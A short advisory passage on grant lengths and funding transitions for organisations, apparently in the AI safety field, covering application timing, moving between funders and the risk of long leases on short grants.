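A six-month grant leaves very little time to secure the next one. If the next funder needs three months to decide and a month to pay, the grantee has to apply after two months, with hardly any results to show. A twelve-month grant allows eight months of work before applying. Applicants should ask for a longer period when the funder permits it, or budget for a few extra months at the end to look for new funding.

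A successful grantee may also have to leave its first funder. The Transformative AI Fund and BlueDot concentrate on early work, so an organisation that grows will need Coefficient, SFF or a donor adviser within a year or two. Project Tailwind handles this better than most, because its grantees can apply for more money whenever their work is going well. But no funder in the table promises a renewal, and the Long-Term Future Fund's closure shows that a grantee can do good work and still lose its funder. A founder who signs a three-year lease on an eighteen-month grant personally takes the risk that funding will run out before the lease does, unless the lease allows the organisation to leave early.
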